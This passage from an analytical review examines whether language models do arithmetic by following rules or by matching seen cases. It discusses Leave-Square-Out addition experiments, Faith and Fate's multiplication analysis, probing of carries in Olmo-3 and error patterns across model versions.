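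An earlier test by Hu and colleagues supports this reading. They gave GPT-3.5 five examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In base-10 addition, GPT-3.5 was less accurate with examples that followed the program line by line than with examples that gave only the answer. In base 9, which it could rarely do unaided, the program helped, while accuracy with the other two kinds of example dropped sharply. So a written rule is most useful where the model has no established method.

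### Replacing the digits with other symbols

A rule for adding columns works the same way whatever symbols stand for the digits. To test whether models have such a rule, Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with letters, so that 1996 + 126 became dcce + dae. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to carry and gave two worked examples.

Accuracy fell steeply from digits to letters in every model tested on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 99.8% to 7.5%. The paper's abstract gives "7.5% or less" as the general result for letters, but its full table has several higher scores, including 9.6% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 56.0% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons at length before answering. Many smaller models scored below 1%.

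The letter task is also harder for reasons unrelated to knowing the rule. The list in the prompt covers only pairs of letters, so in a column with a carry-in, the model has to look up one sum and then add 1 to a result that may already have two letters. A tokenizer may also split a string such as "dcce" into pieces that do not match the individual symbols.

Accuracy fell with length in a way that is compatible with an unreliable procedure. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 55% of letter problems with one to three digits, 24% with four to six, 9% with seven to nine, 4% with ten to twelve and 0.4% with 18 to 20. A model that got each column right 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 55%, 22%, 9%, 4% and 0.3% at the middle of these ranges. This match is only suggestive, because another table in the paper gives the same model just 29% and 0.07% for the two shortest groups.

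Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that skill with digits does not carry over to letters. After training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B solved 97% of them but none of the letter problems. After training on letter problems, it solved 31% of those and no ordinary sums. Its accuracy on letter problems fell from 97% for the shortest numbers to about 1% for ten to twelve digits, so it had not learned a rule that worked at every length.

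Hu and colleagues had found a related effect when they left a square of sums out of training. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition with direct answers, and accuracy dropped along diagonal lines in both the training and the test areas, with no clear hole in the square. Sums on such a line have the same total, and carry boundaries run in the same direction, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether the drops fall on those boundaries. They then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. Accuracy on the training sums was again close to 100%, but a hole appeared in the square.

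Both versions used the same sums and had the same gap in training, so the pretrained model's familiarity with digits had helped it solve sums in the gap. That familiarity may have included real knowledge of how digits add up, but it did not include a method that the model could transfer to letters by learning from examples. Even with digits, when the model had trained only on shorter numbers, its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 51% on six-digit ones.

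### Carries on the page and inside the network

A model that writes out its steps could still calculate the answer internally, without relying on those steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in both the written steps and the model's internal computation. The study tested three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on adding numbers with two, four or six digits. The first version had been trained on example answers, the second had been trained further on preferred answers, and the final one had also been through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

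To look for carries, Dalton trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the network's internal activations. At the end of the prompt, before the network had written any working, the probes identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the first version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time. Two thirds of the way through the working, the probes did little better than guessing.

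These results do not show that the network had worked out the carries. In random sums, a guess based on just one of the two digits in the next column to the right, assuming a carry whenever that digit is 5 or more, is correct 75% of the time. A probe could therefore reach about 74% accuracy by reading the size of a single digit.

Better evidence would come from changing the supposed carry inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Dalton tried this in three ways, using sums in which a different carry-in should alter exactly one digit of the answer:

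- **Pushing the activations along the direction found by the probe** had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
- **Swapping a learned part of the activations between two sums** produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for the first version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. The swapped part took up about half of all the dimensions available.
- **Activation patching**, which replaces whole activations with those from another sum, never produced the predicted answer in 64 cases. It covered the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column in question.

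As Dalton also cautions, the network may still represent carries in a form that these methods miss, for example spread over many tokens and layers. But no one can yet locate a carry inside this model and change it at will.

Written working affects the answer much more clearly. Dalton gave each model either its own working or another version's for 100 sums. The models answered 95% or 96% of the sums correctly with the final version's working and 89% or 91% with the first version's, with little difference between the models reading it. In ten cases, the first version's working ended in a wrong answer, although both models could solve the sum without any working. Given that working, the first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

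Written steps can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. On these same 100 sums, which had only two or four digits, the two models were 99% and 98% accurate without working. On a larger set that included six-digit sums, the final version's accuracy rose from 87% without working to 93% with it, counting only problems where it finished both responses. The first version's gain was smaller, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

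Dalton blocked the model's attention to one written statement at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking statements that apply a carry changed the predictions more in the two later versions than in the first. Blocking formatting or repetitions of the problem had little effect in any version.

The effect on newly written text was less simple. When the final version of the model had to continue its working without access to the line that applied a carry, it changed the relevant digit about as often as when it lost a random line. It could probably recover the carry from the previous line. When it lost both the line that produced the carry and the line that applied it, it made errors more often than when it lost two random lines. But other digits also changed, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so the missing carry was not the only cause of the disruption.

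All three versions were most accurate, at 97% to 100%, on sums in which a carry passes through every column, and least accurate, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits suggest carries but do not form a long chain. A procedure with a small chance of error at each carry would produce the opposite pattern. Familiarity could explain this result, since sums such as 9999 + 1 are standard examples. The sum 9999 + 1 was also the only four-digit test sum Dalton found in the public data from the later stages of training, but Dalton did not search the much larger pretraining data.

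## What do multiplication errors say about matching to seen problems?

Hu and colleagues removed problems from training and looked at what the model could no longer do. A year earlier, in *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had taken a model's correct answers and checked whether the steps behind them were already in its training data, with multiplication as their main example. They concluded that transformers solve such problems by subgraph matching, recalling chunks of computation from training and stringing them together without learning the general procedure.

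### The steps of 7 × 49

A computation graph has a node for every value a procedure produces, with arrows to each node from the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, Dziri and colleagues draw the following 14 nodes.

| Step | Calculation | New nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the digits | | 7, 4, 9 |
| Multiply digits | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 | 63, 28 |
| Split 63 | | digit 3, carry 6 |
| Split 28 | | digit 8, carry 2 |
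| Add the tens column | 8 + 6 | 14 |
| Split 14 | | digit 4, carry 1 |
| Add the hundreds column | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Join the digits | | 343 |

A node's depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows leading to it from an input. The answer here has a depth of six, and its longest chain runs through the carry of 1.

Dziri and colleagues count a step as seen if the graph of any training problem contains the same node, calculated in the same way from the same input digits. The node 28 depends only on 7 and 4, so every training problem that multiplies those two digits contains it. The node 14 also depends on the 9, so it needs a problem such as 7 × 249, where the 7 multiplies a 4 followed by a 9. The node 343 depends on the whole problem.

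Shallow subgraphs can't show whether a model is using cases or rules. Anyone who multiplies by the school method has to know that 7 × 4 = 28, so this fact is both a seen subgraph and a unit rule in Hu and colleagues' sense. Only deeper subgraphs, which combine several steps, would show that a model was recalling something it could have worked out.

### Larger products than those in training

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to give direct answers to multiplication problems of up to three digits by three, or four digits by two. They held out 10% of the roughly 1.8 million problems for validation and another 10% for testing. GPT-3 was almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

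They then trained it with scratchpads on multiplication problems of up to three digits by two. Gallagher (2024), in a post also titled *Faith and Fate*, estimates from the published chart that accuracy on these sizes was 92% to 100%. Accuracy again collapsed on larger problems.

The success on trained sizes is compatible with either kind of reasoning, because the training set contained 80% of all products of those sizes. The failure on larger products is harder to interpret than it looks. A four-digit number requires lines of working for a thousands digit, which the scratchpad model had never written. The sample scratchpad in the paper also leaves out some carries. For 35 × 90, it records the carry of 4 from 5 × 9 = 45, but then adds the partial products 0 and 3150 in one step. In a larger product, that step means adding several long numbers without writing down any carries, so a model could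 have learned every written step as a rule and still fail there.

Longer training did not make either model better at larger products. Dziri and colleagues continued the direct-answer training for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and the scratchpad training for 30,000 steps. They were looking for grokking, which had appeared in modular addition on held-out problems of the same size as the training problems, so testing on larger products was more demanding.

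They also checked whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens caused the errors. They trained a GPT-2-XL network from scratch on about 90 million products of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, and it still could not answer three-by-three-digit test problems. Tokenization is therefore not the whole explanation. But the result doesn't fit matching very well either, since three-by-three products were within the training range and the model had seen plenty of similar ones. Those products made up only about 1% of the data, though, so the model may not have trained on them for long enough.

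### Are seen steps the reason for correct answers?

The most direct evidence for subgraph matching comes from Dziri and colleagues, who counted how often the pieces of each test problem's computation graph appeared in training. At a given depth, the pieces behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. At large depths both frequencies approached zero, because no test problem was in the training set.

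Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they had no access to GPT-3's activations to look for a cause. Problem size is another possible cause. Small products are made of pieces that occur often in training, but they also take fewer steps, so a model that followed the rule with occasional errors would also get more of them right. Comparing pieces of equal depth removes only part of this effect, because products of different sizes contain pieces of the same depth.

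The size of a multiplication problem alone strongly predicts whether a model will get it right. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines a problem's load as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. For most of the models and input formats tested, a curve based only on load explained more than half of the variation in whether an answer was right, even though load doesn't measure which problems a model has seen. More detailed measures that counted carries predicted accuracy only slightly better.

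A second problem is that Dziri and colleagues define the count on the graph that the model itself generated, including its mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 4 = 27, no correct training example can contain that piece, so wrong answers would have lower frequencies whatever had caused the error. Elsewhere they describe the count as covering the computations needed to solve the problem, which would avoid this.

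The count also assumes that the model uses long multiplication, but it may use another method. Balter and colleagues measured how much probability two Qwen3-VL models assigned to short descriptions of different methods. Both assigned more to splitting one number by place value, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, than to working column by column, though the difference was slight for the smaller model. These probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce certain words, and it may use a different method internally.

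Gallagher finds the idea of matching helpful but asks what kind of approximate matching is meant. Changing how a network represents digit positions greatly improved addition of numbers longer than those in training, but helped much less with multiplication. If transformers were generally limited to matching, it is not obvious why addition should be so much easier to fix.

A better test would compare products of the same size and remove a particular combination of steps from training, such as every problem in which 7 multiplies 49. Hu and colleagues' scratchpad experiment comes closer to this, because removing the square from training removed specific facts such as 4 + 4 + 1 without changing the length of the sums.

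### Wrong steps and right answers

Dziri and colleagues also compared each written step with the correct graph and sorted the mistakes into three types:

- A local error is a wrong step from correct values, such as 8 + 6 = 15.
- A propagation error is a correct step from a wrong value, such as writing 5 in the tens column after getting 15.
- A restoration error is a correct value from a wrong step, such as writing 7 × 9 = 62 and then 3 as the units digit.

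Dziri and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with examples in the prompt and for the fine-tuned GPT-3. Nearly all the nodes in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in deeper layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They infer that the models had memorised single steps and could not combine them.

A person who makes occasional slips would produce much the same pattern. In 7 × 49, seven later nodes depend on the product 7 × 9, so one local error there can cause up to seven propagation errors. Deeper nodes also depend on more earlier steps, any of which could have gone wrong. Showing that a model has trouble combining steps would require evidence that local errors are more common at greater depth than the difficulty of each step predicts.

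A model that relied entirely on its working should almost never make restoration errors. Dziri and colleagues found that these errors were frequent in their two other tasks, a logic puzzle and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, but close to zero in multiplication. However, on four-by-two-digit products, which the scratchpad training had left out, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error.

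Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models remembered the products from pretraining, where questions and answers are more common than intermediate steps. That is possible, but there are 810,000 products of this size to remember, and a model might also have calculated or estimated the answer internally while writing faulty steps. The percentage covers only the correct answers, and there may have been few of these because the model had not trained on problems of this size. A node also counted as wrong if it did not appear in the correct graph, so an extra or unusually arranged line of working would be an error even if its arithmetic was right. The finding is good evidence that the written steps did not fully determine the answer, but not that the answer was memorised.

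Omitted partial products were a bigger problem than carries in a more recent set of written solutions. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3-VL models to follow particular methods, which made them worse far more often than better. In the resulting wrong answers, they found 12 omitted partial products in the smaller model and eight in the larger, and no dropped carries in either.

### Why errors accumulate

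*Faith and Fate* also contains two mathematical results about long calculations. The first covers $n$ independent steps whose results are then combined, as when one multiplies a number by each digit of another and adds the partial products. Suppose each step fails with probability $\epsilon$, the failures are independent, the final combination is always right, and wrong parts produce the right total with a probability below $c_n$. Then

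$$P(\text{correct}) < (1-\epsilon)^n + c_n\,\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)^n\bigr)$$

If $c_n$ is negligible and each step fails 1% of the time, accuracy is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

In the second result, each step uses the output of the one before, as with a carry moving from column to column. Let $s_n$ be the probability of being right after $n$ steps and $c$ the greatest chance of getting back to a correct value after a mistake. Then

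$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

As $n$ grows, this bound approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$, which is close to zero when recovery is much rarer than error.

Neither result depends on how a step is carried out. Dziri and colleagues point out that both apply to any estimator that performs well, and a pupil who knows the rules of multiplication but sometimes slips also meets the assumptions. The results therefore don't favour case-based reasoning over an imperfectly executed rule. Balter and colleagues use the same logic to get an accuracy of $(1-p)^N$ after $N$ operations, and they assume nothing about matching.

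The results also do not set a limit on what transformers can multiply, because they do not specify the values of $\epsilon$ and $c$. At an error rate of one step in 10,000, a calculation with 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects it half the time, the long-run bound on its success rate is 98%.

### Multiplication scores since 2023

The original accuracy figures are out of date. In early 2023, ChatGPT got 55% of three-by-three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 got 60% right at that size, 6% at four-by-four digits and none at five-by-five.

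By April 2026, Balter and colleagues had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at loads of up to 100, a range that includes products of two five-digit numbers. Its accuracy began to fall only at a load of around 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 69, slightly above the load of multiplying two four-digit numbers.

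*LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test of seven multiplication problems, with five attempts at each, that added newer models in June 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right, including those at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Those two numbers are an obvious choice for a demonstration, so their product may well have been in the training data.

In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of products right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. It had learned the same facts in training both times. The extra text let it break the product into smaller steps and perhaps check them, which would explain the improvement if the main obstacle was doing too many steps at once. The improvement is also consistent with matching to seen problems, provided the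 matched pieces are small enough to occur often in training.

### Digits that can be guessed without carries

Models often get the first and last digits of a product right when the rest is wrong. Dziri and colleagues explain this with relative information gain, which measures how much knowing some input digits $X$ reduces the uncertainty about an output digit $Y_j$:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y_j, X) = \frac{H(Y_j) - H(Y_j \mid X)}{H(Y_j)}$$

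$H(Y_j)$ is the entropy of the digit, which measures how unpredictable it is, and $H(Y_j \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. A value of 1 means $X$ determines the digit, and 0 means $X$ provides no information about it.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. In 47 × 36, 7 × 6 = 42 gives the final 2, and no carry can change it, so the relative information gain is 1. The first digits of the two numbers narrow down the first digit of the product because they determine its approximate size. Any number in the forties times any number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911, so the product must start with 1. For five-digit numbers, the relative information gain from the first digits is 0.79.

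The gain drops quickly towards the middle of the product. For the second digit from the left, the first digits of the two factors give a gain of 0.09, and for the second digit from the right, their last digits give 0.10. For the six digits in between, no pair of input digits gives more than 0.01. These middle digits depend on many products and on the carries from all the columns to their right, so a model can't get them from a simple association.

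Qiu and colleagues trained a small, single-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers, writing the highest digit first. Its results show the same division very clearly. It got no complete product right, but its accuracy on each digit was as follows.

| Digit, from the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%, rounded) | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

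Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the middle digits. The shortcuts it had learned for the digits at either end are not cases in Hu and colleagues' sense. The rule for the last digit needs only 100 facts and holds for numbers of any length. A network can therefore learn part of multiplication by rule without learning the rest.

### Which part of multiplication is hard?

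Qiu and colleagues also trained single-layer networks on an easier task, multiplying a five-digit number by one digit. They divided it into subtasks, such as multiplying two digits, working out the carry from the column to the right, and adding that carry to the product. In the hardest subtask, the column that receives a carry also produces one.

Their example is 47,134 × 9 = 424,206. In the hundreds column, 1 × 9 = 9 produces no carry by itself, but a carry-in of 3 raises the total to 12, so a 1 carries to the thousands column. The carry-in depends on both the tens and units columns.

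The network learned each subtask after the ones it depends on. Its errors decreased first on digit products without a carry, then on products with a carry and on calculating the carry itself, then on using a carry. The network learned columns that both receive and pass on a carry last, and its progress on them was erratic. It did well on these columns when the single digit was 0 or 1, where there is little to calculate.

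Qiu and colleagues trace the remaining errors to the network's attention. Its three attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to use, together covered three neighbouring digits of the long number, but a carry that passes through several columns can depend on four or more. Increasing the number of heads from three to six only raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. With the answer's digits reversed, the three-head network reached 99.3% because it could use the digits it had already written. The network therefore had trouble with long carries because it attended to too few columns, an explanation that does not require any gap in its training data.

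When multiplying two long numbers, the network had more trouble adding the partial products than carrying. When the second number had only one non-zero digit, the network got every digit of the answer right at least 94% of the time, carries included. Qiu and colleagues then let the first and last digits of the second number vary, with zeros between them. The two partial products overlapped in only two columns, where accuracy fell to 40% and 29%. Accuracy stayed at 96% or more in the four columns to the right of the overlap. Dziri and colleagues' first mathematical result assumes that a model does this addition perfectly.

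Transformers could learn the whole task after changes to the network and its training. With 12 layers, reversed answers and a larger share of products in which the second number had one non-zero digit, accuracy on five-by-five-digit products rose to 99.9%, compared with 79.1% when the answer was in the usual order. Without the extra simple products, a deeper network with reversed answers reached only 8.7%. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that one additional training objective took a two-layer network from complete failure to 99% accuracy.

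Qiu and colleagues tested on a million random multiplication problems that were not in the training data. They describe training on 2,000 batches of 64 problems, or 128,000 of the ten billion possible problems. If the large network was also trained this way, a typical test problem was more than a hundred steps from the nearest training problem on the grid of all possible problems. Recalling similar whole problems could not produce 99.9% accuracy under those conditions. Recalling small steps of the calculation could, but at that level matching is hard to distinguish from following a rule.

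Pretrained models' wrong digits are also evidence of how the errors arose. A carry that is off by one makes the next digit off by one, which changes its parity (whether it is even or odd). Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Most of these errors therefore cannot come from carries that were off by one. They also don't look like digits copied from a neighbouring product, which would match the correct digit's parity only about half the time.

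The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model with much lower accuracy. By contrast, 64% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, as a faulty carry would make them. Errors in different columns therefore seem to have different causes, even within one model.

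## Does failure on left-out problems show that a model works from cases?

Hu and colleagues conclude from models' failures on left-out problems that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases. This conclusion assumes that a model that compares cases would fail on those problems and that a model that follows a rule would not. Both assumptions have counterexamples.

### Three sums and a gap

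A finite set of sums does not determine the answers to other sums. For example, a function that adds correctly, except that it returns 7 whenever both numbers lie between 40 and 60, agrees with all 9,559 training sums in the main Leave-Square-Out experiment. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, make the general point that how a learner handles new examples depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its design and training.

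A table with three known sums is enough to see this.

| | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 20 | 60 |
| **50** | 60 | ? |

Suppose a learner is trained on 10 + 10 = 20, 10 + 50 = 60 and 50 + 10 = 60, then tested on 50 + 50. If it can only give answers of the form $f(a) + g(b)$, with one value for each first number and one for each second number, its answer is fixed. Changing the second number from 10 to 50 adds 40 when the first number is 10, so it must also add 40 when the first number is 50, and the answer is 60 + 60 − 20 = 100. A learner limited to the form $f(a) \times g(b)$ gets 60 × 60 / 20 = 180. If a learner stores a separate value for every pair, the training sums don't determine its answer to 50 + 50. More training sums would soon rule out the multiplicative form, but they would never determine the missing answer for a learner that stores each pair separately.

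The additive learner can solve every problem in the removed square this way, because every number from 40 to 60 still appears in training with partners outside that range. For example, it can compute 47 + 48 from 47 + 10 = 57, 10 + 48 = 58 and 10 + 10 = 20, since 57 + 58 − 20 = 95. It does this without using neighbouring sums or having a procedure for carrying digits.

Lee and colleagues describe the same property in terms of matrices. A table of sums has rank 2, meaning every row is a combination of the same two rows. An algorithm designed for rank-2 tables can therefore reconstruct the whole table from a fraction of its entries. For two-digit addition, such an algorithm and their small transformer both began to add almost perfectly when given about 1,500 randomly chosen sums.

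### Comparing cases without leaving a hole

A learner can also fill the square by comparing cases. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which calculate each answer as a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ measures how similar the new problem $x$ is to the training problem $x_i$, and the model learns the weights $\alpha_i$. In the models they study, similarity depends only on how many parts two problems share, so 47 + 48 is equally similar to 47 + 12 and 47 + 49.

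Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that for a pair missing from training, the answer of such a model always has the form $f(a) + g(b)$. For a training pair, the model can add a third term specific to that pair. This third term takes over part of the answer during training and is absent for new pairs, so the model's answers to new pairs are too close to the average, an effect they call a memorization leak. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the two numbers measured from their average, the model answers

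$$m\,(v_a + v_b), \qquad m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the number of values that appear in training with every possible partner, and $S$ is the weight the model's representation gives to each number separately. The remaining weight, $1 - 2S$, goes to the pair as a unit.

The main addition experiment matches the conditions of this formula almost exactly, with $p = 79$. If $S = 0.4$, $m$ is about 0.994. For 60 + 60, which is 21 above the average total of 99, the model would answer 119.87, which rounds to 120. With rounding, it would get all 441 left-out sums right. If $S = 0.1$, $m$ is about 0.91, and the model would still get 50 + 50 right but would answer 118 for 60 + 60. Its errors would lie in two corners of the square, while GPT-2's were in the middle.

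With $S = 0.4$, this learner would count as rule-based under Hu and colleagues' definition, even though it builds every answer from training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld show the opposite result for very deep networks with random weights, which give nearly all the weight to the pair as a unit and become look-up tables that fail on every new pair.

These are simple models that output a number on a scale, whereas GPT-2 chooses among tokens. But Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained larger image networks, including vision transformers, to add values assigned to categories of pictures. The networks' answers to new pairs were again too close to the average.

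Which cases count as similar depends on how a model represents numbers. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) study a small network that learns a vector for each number, adds the vectors for the two numbers in a problem and decodes the result. A network trained on 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right if its vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8.

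Training can force the vectors into this arrangement. If the network fits its training sums perfectly and its decoder never gives two different points the same answer, any two training sums with the same total must map to the same point. For example, 50 + 10 and 49 + 11 are both 60, so the step from 49 to 50 must equal the step from 10 to 11. With enough such pairs, all the numbers are evenly spaced along a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues found that this takes about 40% of the possible sums.

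Leave-Square-Out leaves more than enough pairs of this kind. The ideal version of the network would map 50 + 50 to the same point as the training sum 39 + 61 and answer 100. It would be reusing a single training case, eleven steps away along each axis of Hu and colleagues' grid. GPT-2 can combine numbers in other ways, so it need not solve the left-out problems like this.

### How psychologists separate rules from examples

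Dasgupta and colleagues took a test from research on how people learn categories. In one version, the learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", then has to name a green circle. A learner that uses the rule "green means dax" will say "dax", and so will one that looks for similar examples.

In another version, the learner also sees a purple circle called a "fep". The rule still gives "dax" for the green circle, but a learner that goes by overall similarity is now undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. A shortage of training data cannot explain this drop in accuracy, because it came from adding a correct example.

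Dasgupta and colleagues checked this measure on learners whose behaviour they knew in advance. A linear model, which can use one feature and ignore the other, did equally well in both versions. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training examples, did much worse in the second version. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones behaved more like the Gaussian process. The researchers therefore treat reliance on rules and reliance on examples as two ends of a scale.

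Leave-Square-Out has no comparable calibration. Hu and colleagues came closest when they used modular-addition networks of a kind that can learn a general algorithm, but they did not check which algorithm those networks had learned.

### A missing case or an incomplete rule?

A program that correctly follows the rule for column addition can also fail in the square if it has to collect its digit facts from the training sums. With the square removed, it lacks the four facts identified earlier, such as 4 + 4 + 1, and gets 261 of the 441 left-out sums right (59%). With a random 70% of the sums instead, it would almost certainly find all 200 facts and score 100%.

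Hu and colleagues' definitions give conflicting verdicts on this program:

- **Sensitivity to the split.** Accuracy falls from 100% to 59% when the left-out problems form a block, so the program reasons by cases.
- **The finite-set criterion.** The program needs 200 facts, which a training set of reasonable size can easily cover, so it reasons by rule.
- **The condition on the training set.** The training sums lack four facts that the program needs, so the test does not apply.

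Hu and colleagues say they designed all their experiments to meet the third condition, and they made sure that every token appeared in training. But seeing every token is not enough to meet that condition for a column adder that stores its facts one by one.

One could reply that a real rule-follower would work out 4 + 4 + 1 in two steps. It would need fewer facts, namely the 100 sums of two digits and the 19 facts for adding one to any total from 0 to 18. It would add 4 + 4 to get 8, then add one to get 9, and the training sums contain both steps. Hu and colleagues allow for such differences, since they say that reasoning is more rule-based when its unit rules are more basic. The triangular holes are good evidence that GPT-2 had not learned to add the carry as a separate step, but a model can lack that ability and still follow a rule with larger units.

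Hu and colleagues themselves write that the scratchpad models "mechanically recite the seen unit rules" without generalising them. An incomplete rule fits this description at least as well as reliance on similar problems does. The failures in direct answers are harder to explain by an incomplete rule, because they depended on distance from the training sums and not on particular digit facts.

### Larger models

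Hu and colleagues tested larger models on base-9 addition, because Llama-2 already knew some ordinary addition and base-9 sums are rarer in training text. To rule out effects of pretraining, they first trained the Llama-2-7B network from random starting values. On numbers from 0 to 99, it got 30.2% of the sums in the usual left-out square right, compared with 92% on a random split. Accuracy on the random split was still below 100% after 500 epochs, which suggests that the network was too large for so few sums and overfitted them.

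Missing digit facts explain little of this drop. In base 9, the numbers from 45 to 53 are written as 50 to 58. All of them lie inside the square, so no training sum has 5 + 5 in the second column from the right. This affects 81 of the 441 left-out sums. A model that added column by column and got only those sums wrong would still score 82%. Dependence on nearby sums better explains a score of 30%.

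The next experiment points the other way. Hu and colleagues extended the range to 0–699 and removed a square from 280 to 420. With a random split the network now reached 100%, but with the square removed it failed on a large part of the left-out sums, mostly those in which both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds column. The following examples are in base 9, where the number after 388 is 400:

| Sum | Correct answer | Network's answer |
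|---|---|---|
| 400 + 388 | 788 | 788 |
| 400 + 400 | 800 | 500 |
| 400 + 401 | 801 | 501 |
| 400 + 402 | 802 | 502 |
| 400 + 403 | 803 | 503 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on the closeness of 400 and 388 without accounting for base 9, in which they differ by 1 rather than 12. But an answer based on 400 + 388 should be close to 788, not 500.

The failures may have another cause. All the base-9 numbers from 400 to 488 lie inside the removed range, so no training sum has 4 + 4 in the hundreds column. Solving 400 + 388 requires only 4 + 3 in that column, which the network could learn from 400 + 300. In the wrong answers, only the hundreds digit is wrong. Sums with 4 + 4 in the hundreds column make up a third of the square, enough to account for a large area of failure.

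The network seems to have handled each column separately, without applying what it had learned about 4 + 4 in the lower columns to the hundreds. GPT-2 with a scratchpad, by contrast, had transferred 4 + 4 from the units to the tens. A network that has to learn the same facts again for each column does not meet the finite-set criterion. Still, the errors depend more on a missing combination of digits than on distance from the training sums.

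Pretraining changed the result. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, the model had no obvious hole but made errors along diagonal lines. A hole returned when letters replaced the digits. They argue that the missing hole does not show rule-based reasoning, for three reasons. The model may depend on cases other than the surrounding ones. Its pretraining data may have contained similar problems, or it may have learned patterns in pretraining that happen to suit base-9 addition. And its accuracy fell on longer numbers, so it had not learned a fully general rule.

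Each of these points is reasonable, but the first makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A hole counts as evidence for case-based reasoning, but the absence of one may only mean that the experimenter removed the wrong cases. Testing the claim would require saying beforehand which problems a model depends on. The diagonal errors do not help identify these problems, because such errors also occur on training sums, where no case is missing.

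The hole returned when the problems used letters, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining had not given the model a general ability to find rules. The result fits that reading, but it also fits a model that knows a rule for digits and has to learn every fact about letters from the examples, including what amount each letter stands for.

GPT-3.5 did much better. Hu and colleagues left out the square of problems in the same range where both addends were from 200 to 500, which made up 18.5% of all the problems, and fine-tuned the model for one epoch. It got 97.5% of the left-out sums right, compared with 99.98% on a random split. Because the remaining errors clustered in one area, they again conclude that the model used case-based reasoning, and they suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases.

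Hu and colleagues tested about 18,000 left-out sums, so the errors are too numerous to be sampling error. But the sum in the middle of the left-out square is 151 steps from the nearest training sum, and GPT-2 had failed on sums only eleven steps away. Their definition sets no minimum size for a drop in accuracy, so it classifies a model that gets 97.5% right the same way as one that gets 30% right.

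GPT-3.5 must also have supplied many digit facts that the fine-tuning sums lacked. The removed range contains every base-9 number with a 3, 4 or 5 in the hundreds column, so nine pairs of hundreds digits have no training examples. These pairs occur in 65% of the left-out sums. Even if all of the model's errors were on those sums, it got about 96% of them right.

Base-10 addition facts would not have been enough to solve the left-out sums. In base 9, 4 + 5 is 10 and 5 + 5 is 11, so in about a fifth of these sums the hundreds column alone produces a carry or a digit that it would not produce in base 10. The model therefore seems to have applied the base-9 facts from the lower columns to the hundreds, or to have combined what it had learned about digits with a new threshold for carrying. Either would be close to what Hu and colleagues call a rule. The result could also be described as the use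 of similar cases at a longer distance, but that description doesn't explain how the model used them.

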